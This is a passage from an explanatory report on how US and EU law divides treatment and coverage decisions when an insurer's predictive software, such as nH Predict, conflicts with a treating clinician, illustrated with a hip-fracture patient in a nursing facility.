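# Who decides on care and coverage when an AI prediction and a clinician disagree

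## Two kinds of decision and who makes each

Health insurers use software to forecast how much care a patient will need, to check requests for payment and to read medical records. Hospitals and clinics use software to help diagnose and treat the same patients. When a program's output conflicts with the treating clinician's judgment, different people decide what care the patient will get and who will pay for it, and they follow different rules. Most of the evidence about payment decisions comes from the United States.

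Suppose an 81-year-old woman breaks her hip. After surgery she moves to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home with the staff to give daily therapy and nursing care. On day 17 she still cannot get out of bed without help or manage the three steps to her front door, and her physical therapist wants two more weeks. Her insurer's software, which compares her with earlier patients of similar age and diagnosis, predicted that she would go home after 16 days.

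The therapist's plan is a treatment decision. It belongs to the treating clinician, the doctor, nurse or therapist who has examined the patient and is responsible for the care, and it needs the patient's consent. The clinician can use software for advice. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), a chapter from the US health policy research organization KFF, lists tools that interpret medical images, estimate a patient's risk of a condition and draft visit records. It also cites surveys in which roughly half of physicians use OpenEvidence, a free clinical support tool. An override is a clinician's decision to act against such a tool's output. Automation bias is the mistaken tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it.

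The coverage decision is whether the insurer will pay for those two weeks. The insurer makes this decision, and the therapist supplies evidence, such as her notes on how far the woman can walk and who is at home to help her. The Conversation's *How artificial intelligence controls your health insurance coverage* (2025) makes the same distinction between doctors and hospitals, which use AI to diagnose and treat, and insurers, which use it to decide whether to pay for what the doctors recommend. A coverage decision that refuses, reduces or ends payment is called a denial, or in legal language an adverse determination.

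A coverage denial does not formally change the treatment decision. The therapist can keep her plan and the facility can carry it out, but someone has to pay for the stay. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), the average payment for a skilled nursing stay under traditional Medicare was $16,000 in 2023. Two extra weeks could cost a large part of that. A family that cannot find the money takes the patient home, whatever the therapist recommends. An appeal may later restore the payment, but by then the patient may have gone weeks without daily therapy. A patient with savings can stay, and a facility can absorb the cost of a few days, but for most people in this position the insurer's decision probably determines whether they remain in the facility.

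### Medicare, Medicare Advantage and employer plans

Medicare is the US federal health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, and the woman could have either of its two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and nursing facilities directly and rarely requires advance approval outside a new trial of AI-assisted review. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum per member, and the insurer pays for the member's Medicare benefits out of that sum. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, runs Medicare and regulates the Medicare Advantage insurers.

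More than half of people with Medicare belong to a Medicare Advantage plan, KFF reports, and 95% of those members in 2026 are in plans that require advance approval for a skilled nursing stay. Insurers made nearly 53 million advance approval decisions of all kinds for Medicare Advantage members in 2024. The woman's choice of plan, which she may have made years before her fall, therefore strongly affects whether anyone outside the facility reviews her stay while she is there.

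Younger patients mostly get insurance through an employer, where the dividing line is less visible. Some employers buy a policy from an insurer, which then pays the claims and is subject to state insurance law. Others self-insure, which means they pay claims from their own funds, commonly hire an insurer to administer them, and are subject to the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. A model bill on prior authorization from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, NCOIL (2025), exempts self-insured plans. A state law based on that bill would protect a worker whose employer bought a policy but not a worker in a self-insured plan, even if both carry cards with the same insurer's logo.

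### From request to denial

In utilization review, an insurer checks whether care meets its coverage criteria. The main criterion is medical necessity, the standard a service must meet before the insurer owes payment. Depending on the plan, the definition of medical necessity comes from a law, the insurance contract or written clinical criteria. Nebraska's insurance law, as the legal database CounselStack reproduces it, counts screening procedures, clinical protocols and practice guidelines among these clinical criteria.

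Insurers can also refuse coverage on grounds other than medical necessity. A state insurance rule on Justia, another legal database, lists appropriateness, health care setting, level of care and effectiveness alongside medical necessity. An insurer can therefore agree that the woman needs therapy but stop paying for the facility because it thinks a therapist could visit her at home. This matters a great deal in post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, because a patient may receive it in a skilled nursing facility, a rehabilitation hospital, a long-term acute care hospital or at home.

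Prior authorization is utilization review before the patient gets the service. Continued-stay review, which Nebraska's law calls concurrent review, determines whether the insurer keeps paying while the patient is in a facility. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the US states' chief insurance regulators agree on common standards, treats a refusal at either point as an adverse determination in its model act on external review, which names both admissions and continued stays. The woman in the example has been through both kinds of review, since her insurer approved her admission and is now deciding whether to pay for her third week. Insurers also review claims after the care is over, when only the bill is in dispute. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, cites KFF's description of this claims review as a related but distinct step that determines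 whether and how much the insurer pays.

Two people on the insurer's side matter most during a stay. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient's progress and can approve further days but cannot deny them. A medical director, a physician who works for the insurer as an employee or contractor, reviews the cases that may end in denial. In *AI in Health Care*, Hutson (2026) testified for the Texas association of health plans that only a physician in Texas may deny a prior authorization request or decide the appeal; the other legal requirements for the decider depend on the plan. The patient or clinician can appeal a denial, and the overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that are reversed.

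### Why insurers review care, and what clinicians hold against it

Some care does patients little good, and other people pay for it through premiums and taxes. KFF says insurers use prior authorization to reduce unnecessary or low-value care and to restrain costs. They apply it most often to expensive services. Some bills are also dishonest. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner (Humphreys, 2025), lists the patterns that insurers want software to catch, including phantom billing (charging for services that nobody gave), upcoding (billing for a costlier service than the patient received) and kickbacks for referrals. Of the 76 individual-market insurers that answered the survey, 39 use AI to detect fraud by medical providers, or plan or are exploring doing so. This count does not show how much fraud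 there is.

A treating clinician can have a financial stake in the decision without being dishonest. When an insurer pays a facility by the day, each extra day brings in money, and the therapist who recommends two more weeks usually works for that facility. She may be right that the patient needs the time. But she sees only her own patients, so she may not be able to tell if her facility keeps everyone a week longer than others do, while an insurer with records from hundreds of facilities can. This is the best argument for an outside check. It is also an argument for giving the outsider data on many patients, which forecasting software uses to make its predictions.

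But checking can itself harm patients, for example by delaying care. The Office of Inspector General, the watchdog of the US health department, found that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, KFF reports. Many Medicare Advantage members owe a daily share of their hospital costs, so the wait can raise their bills as well as slow their recovery. In the American Medical Association's *Prior Authorization* (2026), a presentation to state regulators, 26% of 1,000 practicing physicians reported that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient in their care. That figure relies on physicians' recall and comes from an association that campaigns against prior authorization. It is also a share of physicians, so it doesn't show how often requests lead to harm. The American Hospital Association's *Prior Authorization and Health Plan Accountability*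 (2026) makes the same complaint and adds that some patients abandon care altogether.

Clinicians also object to the reviewer's distance from the patient. If nobody has written down the three steps at the front door, a medical director reads a file about a woman who can walk 40 meters on a level corridor and seems ready to leave. The insurer also has a financial stake, opposite to the facility's, because it receives a fixed sum per member and keeps what it does not spend on care. KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* reports that executives of nearly every major health insurer told Wall Street analysts that AI in coverage decisions would help save money. Those savings could come from cheaper paperwork, fewer approved services or both.

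Insurers and clinicians can each explain the pattern of denials in their own favor. According to KFF's report on the Inspector General's findings, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, 54% for inpatient rehabilitation and 12% for skilled nursing, compared with less than 8% for all services. Insurers can argue that unneeded care wastes the most money where stays are expensive, averaging $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for long-term care hospitals. Clinicians can argue that these are the sickest patients in the system. Denial rates alone don't show who is right, because they don't measure how many of the refused patients needed the care. The two sides' financial interests are also less separate than the dispute suggests, since Humphreys counts 14 insurers in the individual market that own groups of care providers and 12 that belong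 to one.

### The software, and how many insurers use it

The programs that enter these decisions fall into four broad types, though a single product may combine several.

- Forecasts of need estimate what will happen to a patient, such as how long she will stay or whether she will return to the hospital. nH Predict, which forecasts length of stay in post-acute care, is an example.
- Rule matching compares the facts of a request with written coverage criteria and approves the request if it meets them all.
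- Screening of requests sorts the incoming pile. A program estimates how likely a request is to meet medical necessity, approves those above a set threshold and passes the rest to a person.
- Language models read clinical notes, pull out the relevant facts and write a summary or a draft for a reviewer.

Each type can fail in a different way. A forecast that is accurate on average can be wrong about a particular patient. Rule matching can give the wrong result if the criteria are poor or the form omits relevant facts. Screening programs learn from past decisions. One insurer described a product from a vendor, Cohere, that looks for patterns in authorizations that clinicians reviewed earlier. If those clinicians refused care that patients needed, the program can learn to withhold approval in similar cases. KFF Health News reports this danger, citing research at Stanford University. A language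 model's summary can leave out important information. Clinicians have such tools too. According to KFF's chapter, providers and patients use AI to draft appeals.

The descriptions from insurers come from the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, the association's latest survey of health insurers. Sixteen states questioned 93 companies between November 2024 and January 2025, as the NAIC (2025) explained on releasing the results, and 78 of them, or 84%, said that they already used AI in some part of the business. Another eight planned or were exploring it, which brings the total to 92%. (An article in the association's own journal, Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*, gives 84% as the share that use, plan or explore AI, but the survey's table counts only current users.)

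"Some part of the business" includes marketing. The answers on reviewing care are more telling, and they differ sharply between approvals and denials:

| Use of AI among 76 insurers in the individual market | Use, plan or explore | Already in production |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing prior authorization requests for approval | 52 (68%) | 29 |
| Reviewing prior authorization requests for denial | 9 (12%) | 4 |

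Of the same 76 insurers, 14 reported using, planning or exploring AI for concurrent review, the kind of review the woman with the broken hip faces. These counts are rough. Elsewhere in the survey, only 18 companies reported having AI for prior authorization in production across all their lines of business, which is hard to reconcile with 29 in one market. The survey's definition of AI also suits this purpose poorly, because it includes some ordinary statistical models and excludes fixed scorecards. The survey covers neither Medicare Advantage nor self-insured employer plans, so it cannot show how common AI is among the insurers that decide on most older patients' nursing stays. The answers are nearly two years old, and the shares today are probably higher.

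Several insurers told the NAIC that their software may approve a request but only a person may deny one. That rule is a real protection, but the software still plays a part in denials, because the requests it does not approve reach the reviewer as doubtful cases, perhaps with a forecast or summary attached. A life insurers' association asked state regulators to exempt algorithms that make no decisions on their own from a new examination tool. According to minutes from the NAIC (2026), the regulators refused because such systems still influence the people who decide. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes a later draft of the tool, which directs examiners to consider whether the human reviewer has real authority to reverse a decision and whether overrides ever happen.

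## What the law requires the decider to weigh

Federal rules list what a Medicare Advantage insurer must consider before it stops paying for care. The rules for employer plans are looser, and state laws on AI cover only some patients. Suppose the woman with the broken hip belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, and its medical director is about to end payment on day 17 because the software predicted a 16-day stay.

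### The Medicare Advantage rule

In coverage rules issued in April 2023 and effective from January 2024, CMS concluded that a Medicare Advantage insurer may not deny a service that traditional Medicare would cover, whatever the insurer calls the policy behind the denial. CMS's manuals had long told insurers not to be more restrictive than traditional Medicare, and the 2023 rule made that instruction a regulation. CMS explained its reasons in the Federal Register (2023). The Inspector General had found in 2022 that some insurers refused requests that met traditional Medicare's guidelines, and CMS had heard complaints that plan clinicians refused care in fields where they had no expertise.

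Section 422.101(b) of the regulations controls which coverage criteria the medical director can use. *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, in the government's online copy of the regulations (eCFR), gives the text in force in July 2026. An insurer must follow the general conditions in Medicare law, CMS's national coverage determinations and the written decisions of Medicare's regional contractors. For a skilled nursing stay, the general conditions are in part 409 of the regulations. In outline, the patient must need skilled nursing or therapy daily, and it must be impractical to provide that care outside a facility. Medicare also caps the benefit at 100 days, but below the cap, coverage doesn't depend on how long similar patients usually stay. The medical director must therefore ask whether the woman still needs daily therapy and whether she could realistically get it at home. The medical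 director can't answer either question from the 16-day forecast, but the three steps at her front door are relevant to the second.

An insurer may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are not "fully established." This applies when no Medicare criteria exist, when a coverage determination explicitly allows coverage beyond the cases it lists, or when a general provision needs more detail before reviewers can apply it consistently. The insurer must base its additions on widely used treatment guidelines or strong clinical research, and publish them with its evidence and reasoning. If it claims to be clarifying a general provision, it must also show that the clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh the harms, including those from delayed care. This last justification is probably the easiest to stretch, since an insurer can argue that a word like "practical" always needs more detail.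 CMS proposed further changes to the rules on internal criteria but postponed them in April 2025, as AHA (2025) reported.

Section 422.101(c) lists what the medical director has to weigh. A decision on medical necessity must take account of all of the following:

- the coverage criteria that the regulation permits, and no others
- whether the service is "reasonable and necessary" under the Medicare statute
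- the patient's medical history (including how well she functions), physician recommendations and clinical notes
- where appropriate, the involvement of the insurer's medical director

The insurer must consider every item on the list, so it can't skip the therapist's notes even if its forecasts are usually right. But the regulation does not rank the items. If the notes favor two more weeks and the medical director reads the criteria differently, he can still deny payment, as long as he has considered the notes and applied the right criteria. The text also refers to *physician* recommendations, and a physical therapist is not a physician. On a literal reading, her opinion counts as part of the clinical notes unless the facility's doctor adopts it, so she has good reason to ask the doctor to do so in writing.

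Section 422.566(d) covers who must review a denial. The earlier wording, which FindLaw still reproduces, required a licensed physician or other appropriate professional with "sufficient medical and other expertise." Since 2024, the reviewer has needed expertise in the field of medicine or health care appropriate to the service, and must know Medicare's coverage criteria. AHA's *CMS Finalizes CY 2024 Medicare Advantage Rule* (2023) described the change as a way to promote clinical validity. Caroline Fife, a physician who posted the new text in Intellicure's *Medicare Posts Final Rule for 2024 Policy Changes to Medicare Advantage Plans*, saw a problem for her field, wound care, which has no recognized specialty. Rehabilitation after a hip fracture has a milder version of this problem, because a rehabilitation physician, a geriatrician and a physical therapist could each claim the relevant expertise.

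The federal rule does not always require a doctor to review a denial, and it does not require the reviewer to examine the patient or call her therapist. It applies only when the insurer expects to deny all or part of a request as not medically necessary, so an insurer can let software approve requests without a clinician. This fits the practice several insurers described to the NAIC.

### What CMS has said about algorithms

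Insurers asked CMS whether the new rules banned algorithms. In a memo of February 6, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*, CMS replied that insurers can use software to assist with coverage decisions but remain responsible for following every rule above. An algorithm would break section 422.101(c) if it decided coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own medical history, her physician's recommendations or her clinical notes.

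Under the memo, an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end post-acute care on the prediction alone. It may stop paying for the woman's care only if she no longer meets the criteria for that level of care when payment stops, and it must establish this by reassessing her condition before it issues the notice. If the medical director stops payment on day 17 because the forecast was 16 days, the denial is unlawful. If he reads a current assessment and concludes that she could safely have therapy at home, the denial may be lawful even though the forecast prompted him to look. CMS did not say who must do the reassessment or whether it has to be in person.

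CMS also bars an insurer from sending a patient somewhere cheaper if her attending physician orders care in a skilled nursing facility and she meets the criteria for it. The insurer can offer home care as an alternative, but she can refuse. If the insurer later ends her stay, it has the burden of proof in a fast-track appeal and must explain in detail why she no longer qualifies.

Published criteria do not change from one patient to the next, so CMS also told insurers not to use AI to shift them over time or to apply criteria that they had not made public. A forecast can become an unpublished criterion without anyone intending it. If reviewers start looking for reasons to end payment whenever a patient passes her predicted date, the date works as a limit on her stay. The memo is less clear about the purpose of a forecast. It says that insurers should use software only to make sure they follow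 the posted criteria, yet it also permits forecasts of length of stay, which are not coverage criteria.

This kind of memo explains a regulation but does not have the force of law by itself, so an insurer could ask a court to read the regulation differently. CMS can enforce the underlying rules with warning letters, corrective action plans, fines and limits on enrollment or marketing. For 2024, it planned to audit insurers serving about 88% of Medicare Advantage members and have physicians recheck denied requests. Audits can correct an insurer's practices, but not in time for a patient who has to decide this week whether to leave.

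In November 2024, CMS (2024) proposed adding AI guardrails to the regulations. Patil and Graham, in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*, explain that the proposal would have barred plans from discriminating against members when using AI. CMS dropped it in April 2025, and its fact sheet on the final rule, *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025), lists the guardrails among three proposals that it would not finalize. According to RISE Health's *First look at the 2026 Medicare Advantage final rule*, CMS acknowledged broad interest in regulating AI and said it would keep considering the matter.

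Dropping the proposal left the 2023 rule and the 2024 memo in place. In the memo, CMS had reminded insurers that the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and had told them to check their software for bias before using it. The same 2025 rule also helped patients in the woman's position, because in it CMS clarified that an insurer's decision during a stay is subject to the same appeal rules as one made before or after it.

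### How much the treating clinician's opinion counts

Federal agencies and courts differ on whether a treating clinician deserves more weight than a reviewer who works from the file. Medicare defers most to the doctor who admits a patient to a hospital. Payment depends mainly on whether that doctor expects the patient to need hospital care spanning at least two midnights. In the 2024 memo, CMS told insurers to defer to the doctor's judgment as long as it was reasonable given the complex medical factors in the record. The insurer can't deny the admission merely because the patient recovered faster than expected.

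The memo contains no such instruction for a continued nursing stay. In 1993, the agency that later became CMS ruled that there is no presumption in favor of the treating physician for hospital and skilled nursing coverage, and that decision-makers should weigh the physician's opinion against the whole record. The therapist's side therefore has to make its case with evidence. A note that the woman "needs more rehab" will persuade few reviewers, but a record of what she tried on the stairs and what happened gives the medical director specific evidence to address.

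Social Security's disability program once went much further. Under a 1991 regulation, the agency had to give a treating doctor's opinion controlling weight if it was well supported by accepted clinical or laboratory techniques and did not conflict with other substantial evidence. If an opinion fell short of that standard, the agency still weighed it according to the length of the relationship, the doctor's specialty, and other factors. The agency reasoned that a doctor who has seen someone for years knows things the doctor would not learn from a single examination or a file. For claims filed since March 27, 2017, the agency no longer gives any medical opinion automatic weight. It judges how persuasive each opinion is, mainly by the evidence behind it and its consistency with the rest of the record.

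The US Supreme Court refused to extend the older rule to employer plans in *Black & Decker Disability Plan v. Nord* (2003). Kenneth Nord had a degenerative spinal disease, and his doctor judged that he could not work. A neurologist who examined him for the plan thought he could do sedentary work with pain medication, and the plan denied him disability benefits. A federal appeals court ruled for Nord because the plan had not adequately justified rejecting his doctor's opinion. The Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside. It held that a plan may not arbitrarily refuse to credit reliable evidence, including a treating doctor's opinion. It also held that courts cannot require a plan to give that opinion special weight or impose a separate duty to explain why the plan preferred another.

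In Nord, the Supreme Court also gave practical reasons for not requiring plans to give special weight to a treating doctor's opinion. A treating doctor may have known the patient only briefly, or may lack the expertise of the plan's specialist. The doctor may also favor the patient in a close case, just as a consultant whom plans hire repeatedly may favor denial. The Court did not claim to know which bias was worse. The case concerned disability pay, but lower courts have applied its reasoning to medical claims too. The Labor Department has since softened the ruling's effect on disability claims by requiring plans to explain why they disagree with the claimant's treating professionals, but this requirement does not cover ordinary claims for medical care.

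Courts often defer to the plan as well. Under *Firestone Tire & Rubber v. Bruch* (1989), a judge decides the claim afresh unless the plan's documents give its administrator discretion. Many plans do give that discretion, and the judge then asks only whether the denial was reasonable. In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court recognized that an insurer has a conflict of interest when it both decides and pays claims, but treated the conflict as one factor for the judge to weigh. A worker whose doctor has the better argument can therefore still lose, because she may have to show that no reasonable administrator would have denied the claim on that record.

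### State laws, tested on one case

Since 2024, several states have passed laws on denials that involve software. Most require a clinician to make the decision, but they differ on how much of the work the clinician has to do. Suppose the woman is 60 and has a policy regulated by her state. The insurer's software recommends ending payment, and a doctor signs the denial.

| Law | Main restriction | If a doctor signs the software's recommendation |
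|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (2024) | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | Lawful only if a competent clinician made the decision after considering the provider's recommendation and the patient's circumstances |
| Maryland HB 820 (2025) | Software may not deny, delay or modify care or replace the clinician's role in the decision | Similar to California |
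| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | The medical director must review each medical necessity denial individually and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation | Unlawful if the signature merely adopts the recommendation |
| Texas SB 815 (2025) | An automated system may not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" | Possibly unlawful even if the doctor reviews the case |
| Nebraska LB 77 (2025) | An AI algorithm may not be the sole basis for a denial | Probably lawful if the doctor has another basis for the decision |

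California regulates the software as well as the person who signs. A tool used to review medical necessity must draw on the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, and may not base its determination solely on a group data set. This rule seems aimed at forecasts like the one that gave the woman 16 days, but its effect is uncertain. Her forecast came from the records of other patients, whom the software selected using her age and diagnosis. An insurer would argue that using those details makes the result individual. Her lawyer would reply that the software had no information about her stairs or her progress in therapy. The statute doesn't specify how much of a patient's record a tool must use.

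Maryland borrowed much of California's language and added more supervision. Insurers must review how their tools perform at least once a quarter and tell the state regulator whether they used one to make adverse decisions. The regulator can then look for unusual patterns, which a patient with one denial letter cannot do.

Arizona's law took effect on July 1, 2026. Earlier drafts named AI, but the final text does not. It requires the medical director to exercise independent medical judgment whether the recommendation comes from a program, a nurse or an outside contractor. This change arguably improves the law, because an insurer cannot escape it by arguing that its scorecard is too simple to count as AI. The difficulty is that the law bars the director from relying "solely" on a recommendation, and a doctor who glances at the diagnosis before accepting one has relied on something else, though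 hardly on enough to form a judgment.

Texas has the strictest wording. Its definition of an automated decision system includes software that suggests or recommends a decision, and the law bars such a system from making a denial even in part. On a broad reading, software whose recommendation influences the doctor has partly made the denial. An insurer would answer that the doctor alone made it and that the program only supplied information. The law permits software for administrative support and fraud detection, but it is unclear whether that covers a program that summarizes the record and highlights reasons to refuse. Courts have not yet settled the difference between administrative support and partly making a denial.

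None of the five laws sets a minimum time for the clinician's review. The gap matters because patients suing Cigna allege that its doctors signed denials in batches without opening the files. If that is true, the insurer would have trouble defending those denials under California's or Arizona's law, but someone would first have to obtain records showing how the doctors worked.

### Plans that state laws do not reach

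These state laws would not protect the woman because she is in a Medicare Advantage plan. The Medicare statute overrides state law for such plans except on licensing and solvency, so CMS's regulations govern the review of her stay. In 2025, a federal judge in the *Lokken* litigation over nH Predict dismissed most of the patients' state-law claims for this reason but let their contract claims continue.

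Self-insured employer plans are also exempt from state insurance law, but for a different reason. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans. It exempts laws that regulate insurance, but it forbids states to treat a self-insured plan as an insurer. Texas's SB 815 therefore generally does not protect workers in self-insured plans, which cover most Americans with employer insurance.

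Federal law gives workers in private employers' health plans less protection at the first decision than it gives Medicare Advantage members. The Labor Department's claims rules require the plan to consult a health professional with suitable training when a patient appeals a denial based on medical judgment, but not when the plan first denies the claim. In principle, a clerk could issue that first denial on software's recommendation, although the plan's own terms may require a clinician and its managers must still act prudently.

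The federal government has also tried to curb state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that the department considered too burdensome. The order cannot repeal a state statute, and as of early October 2026 Congress does not appear to have used its power to override these insurance laws.

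A general federal law on AI might not override these state laws. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, courts do not read a federal statute as displacing state insurance regulation unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. Congress could draft a law to avoid this rule, and a court might find that a broad enough override did so. Arizona's law would be the hardest to challenge, because it regulates a medical director's judgment without mentioning AI.

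### Software at the bedside

Clinicians have more freedom than insurers to follow or ignore a program's advice. No general federal rule requires a doctor to document why she rejected an alert, or to have a second doctor approve a treatment plan that software suggested. Licensing rules and negligence law mainly govern her decisions. States have begun to add specific duties. In Texas, a practitioner who uses AI to help with diagnosis must review the records it produces and tell patients that she uses it.

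Discrimination law applies directly to clinical software. A 2024 regulation under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers "patient care decision support tools," a term that includes paper scoring charts as well as AI. Hospitals and clinicians who receive federal health funds must make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool uses race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. They don't have to abandon every such tool, since some of these inputs, such as age, are often medically relevant. A program can also disadvantage a group without using any of these inputs, for instance by treating past spending as a measure of medical need. The general ban on discrimination still applies in that case, although the required check for these inputs would not reveal the problem.

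The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted certain programs that give recommendations to health professionals and let them independently review the basis for each one, so that the professionals do not have to rely primarily on the program. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify. The FDA loosened its approach in January 2026, when it said in guidance that it does not intend to enforce device requirements against an otherwise qualifying program merely because it gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. That leaves more of the checking to clinicians, who need to be able to understand the program's reasons and have time to read them.

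The FDA usually will not review an insurer's forecast of length of stay. The 2016 law excludes administrative software from the definition of a device, and its examples include analyzing past claims to predict future use of care. The exclusion refers to the administration of health care facilities, so one could argue that it doesn't cover insurers, but a program intended to guide payment rather than treatment is hard to describe as a medical device anyway. A hospital program that recommends a treatment may therefore be tested for safety and effectiveness when an insurer's program is not, even when the insurer's program has more influence on whether the patient stays in care.

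### Liability for following or rejecting a tool

If treatment harms a patient, a court generally asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have in the same circumstances. The software's advice is evidence on that question but does not settle it. If a program recommends sending a patient home and the doctor agrees despite signs of infection, she cannot defend herself merely by pointing to the program's advice. If the program warns of infection and she dismisses the warning without examining the patient, the patient's lawyer will use the warning against her. If she examines the patient, finds a good reason to disagree and records it, she has a much stronger defense, even if the program turns out to be right.

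Current practice sets the legal standard of care, so it is legally safer for a doctor to follow a program that recommends the usual treatment than one that recommends something unusual. This protects patients from untested advice, but it can also discourage a doctor from acting on a program that has found something real but unfamiliar. As good tools become common, failing to use one may become negligent. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so these predictions rest mostly on older law. A hospital may share liability for choosing or maintaining a tool badly, and a developer may be liable for a defective product, although courts have not consistently treated software as a product.

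A treating clinician can also be liable after an insurer refuses to pay. In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), a surgeon asked California's public insurance program for eight more hospital days for a patient with circulation problems. A reviewer approved four. When those ran out, the surgeon discharged her without asking for more, and she later lost her leg. The appeals court held the program not liable on those facts. It also said that a doctor who disagrees with a payer's limit but complies without protest cannot avoid responsibility for the patient's care. The woman's therapist and the facility's doctor should therefore object in writing if they think she is leaving too soon. *Wickline* is a state decision about a doctor who discharged a patient, but courts elsewhere could apply the same reasoning to the therapist and the facility's doctor.

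Insurers often face less liability than doctors. Ruby Calad, a patient in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), left the hospital after surgery when an insurer's nurse decided that she did not qualify for the longer stay her doctor had recommended. She developed complications and sued under a Texas law that made insurers liable for careless coverage decisions. The Supreme Court held that federal benefits law barred her claim. Patients in employer plans, including plans that buy insurance, can usually recover the unpaid benefit but not compensation for the resulting injury. An insurer that wrongly relies on software to stop paying for a hospital stay may therefore owe only the cost of the stay, while a doctor who wrongly relies on it to send the patient home may owe damages for the injury.

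### The European Union's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, whether an insurer, a bank or a public agency makes it. There are exceptions when a contract requires the decision, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented, and they are narrower when the decision uses health data. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

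The word "solely" creates the same difficulty here as in Arizona, but the EU's highest court has begun to address it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency calculated scores and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By analogy, a company that forecasts a patient's length of stay might be making the decision when it issues the forecast, even though the insurer's doctor signs the denial later. The court has not applied this reasoning to a health insurer, and evidence that the doctor often departs from the forecast would weaken the argument.

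Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act also requires that people who oversee such a system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and it mentions the danger of automation bias. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits, including health care services. For private health insurance, it lists risk assessment and pricing but not decisions on individual claims. A public health fund that used software to end the woman's stay would probably fall under the high-risk rules, while a private insurer that did the same might not.

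## How a forecast of length of stay enters a coverage decision

Federal rules let a Medicare Advantage insurer forecast how long a patient will stay, but forbid it to end her care based on the forecast alone. Whether an insurer follows this rule depends on which staff see the forecast and what they do with it. The best-documented forecasting tool is nH Predict, because patients sued UnitedHealth Group over it and the company has had to describe it in court.

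The program belongs to naviHealth, a company that reviews post-acute care for Medicare Advantage insurers. naviHealth began reviewing care for UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, in July 2019, and UnitedHealth Group bought it in May 2020. The price was roughly $2.5 billion, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. naviHealth also still works for other insurers.

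Two naviHealth executives described the program and the review process in declarations made under penalty of perjury on February 4, 2026. Allysia Druga is vice president of clinical operations, and Andrea Vogler is a physician who oversees the training of medical directors. Their declarations accompany UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a brief in which the company's lawyers argued against handing over more documents. The executives did not swear to the brief, and on one important point the lawyers claim more in it than the executives do in their declarations.

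### What goes into nH Predict and what comes out

STAT, a health news outlet that investigated naviHealth in 2023, reported that staff enter details such as the patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical function. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the program compares the patient with earlier patients in a database of about six million. Druga swore that the model's data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities. For the woman with the broken hip, the inputs would include her age, her fracture and how well she moves. The form may not have a field for the three steps at her front door.

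UnitedHealth has not published how the program measures similarity or how it turns the matches into a prediction. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that Optum, the division that includes naviHealth, says the tool is not generative AI (the technology behind chatbots). The method could still range from a simple average of the closest matches to a more elaborate statistical model.

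In UnitedHealth Group's filing, Druga listed what the report gives its readers:

- how much function the patient may regain in the facility
- how long she may stay
- how intensive her therapy may be
- how much help she will need from a caregiver when she leaves
- how likely she is to go back to the hospital
- where similar patients went when they left

The facility, the care coordinator, the patient and her family can all receive this information. If the report suggests that she will need help with washing and dressing, her family can arrange it before she leaves, and the coordinator can order a walking frame. This planning can shorten a stay without depriving anyone of care, because some patients stay in a facility only because they are waiting for equipment or a home aide.

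The estimate of length of stay is harder to interpret. Past stays in the database ended when patients left the facility, whether or not they were ready to leave. Some patients recovered, some went back to the hospital, and others left because their insurer stopped paying. If the model treats all these stays alike, its forecast partly reflects earlier coverage decisions. And if staff hold new patients to the forecast, their stays will seem to confirm it. naviHealth has not disclosed whether it corrects for this.

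### From the forecast to the notice

Suppose the woman enters the facility and nH Predict estimates a 16-day stay. A care coordinator uses the report to plan her discharge and to help choose the date of her next medical necessity review. According to Druga, the coordinator makes the final decision on that date using clinical judgment. The coordinator might choose day 14.

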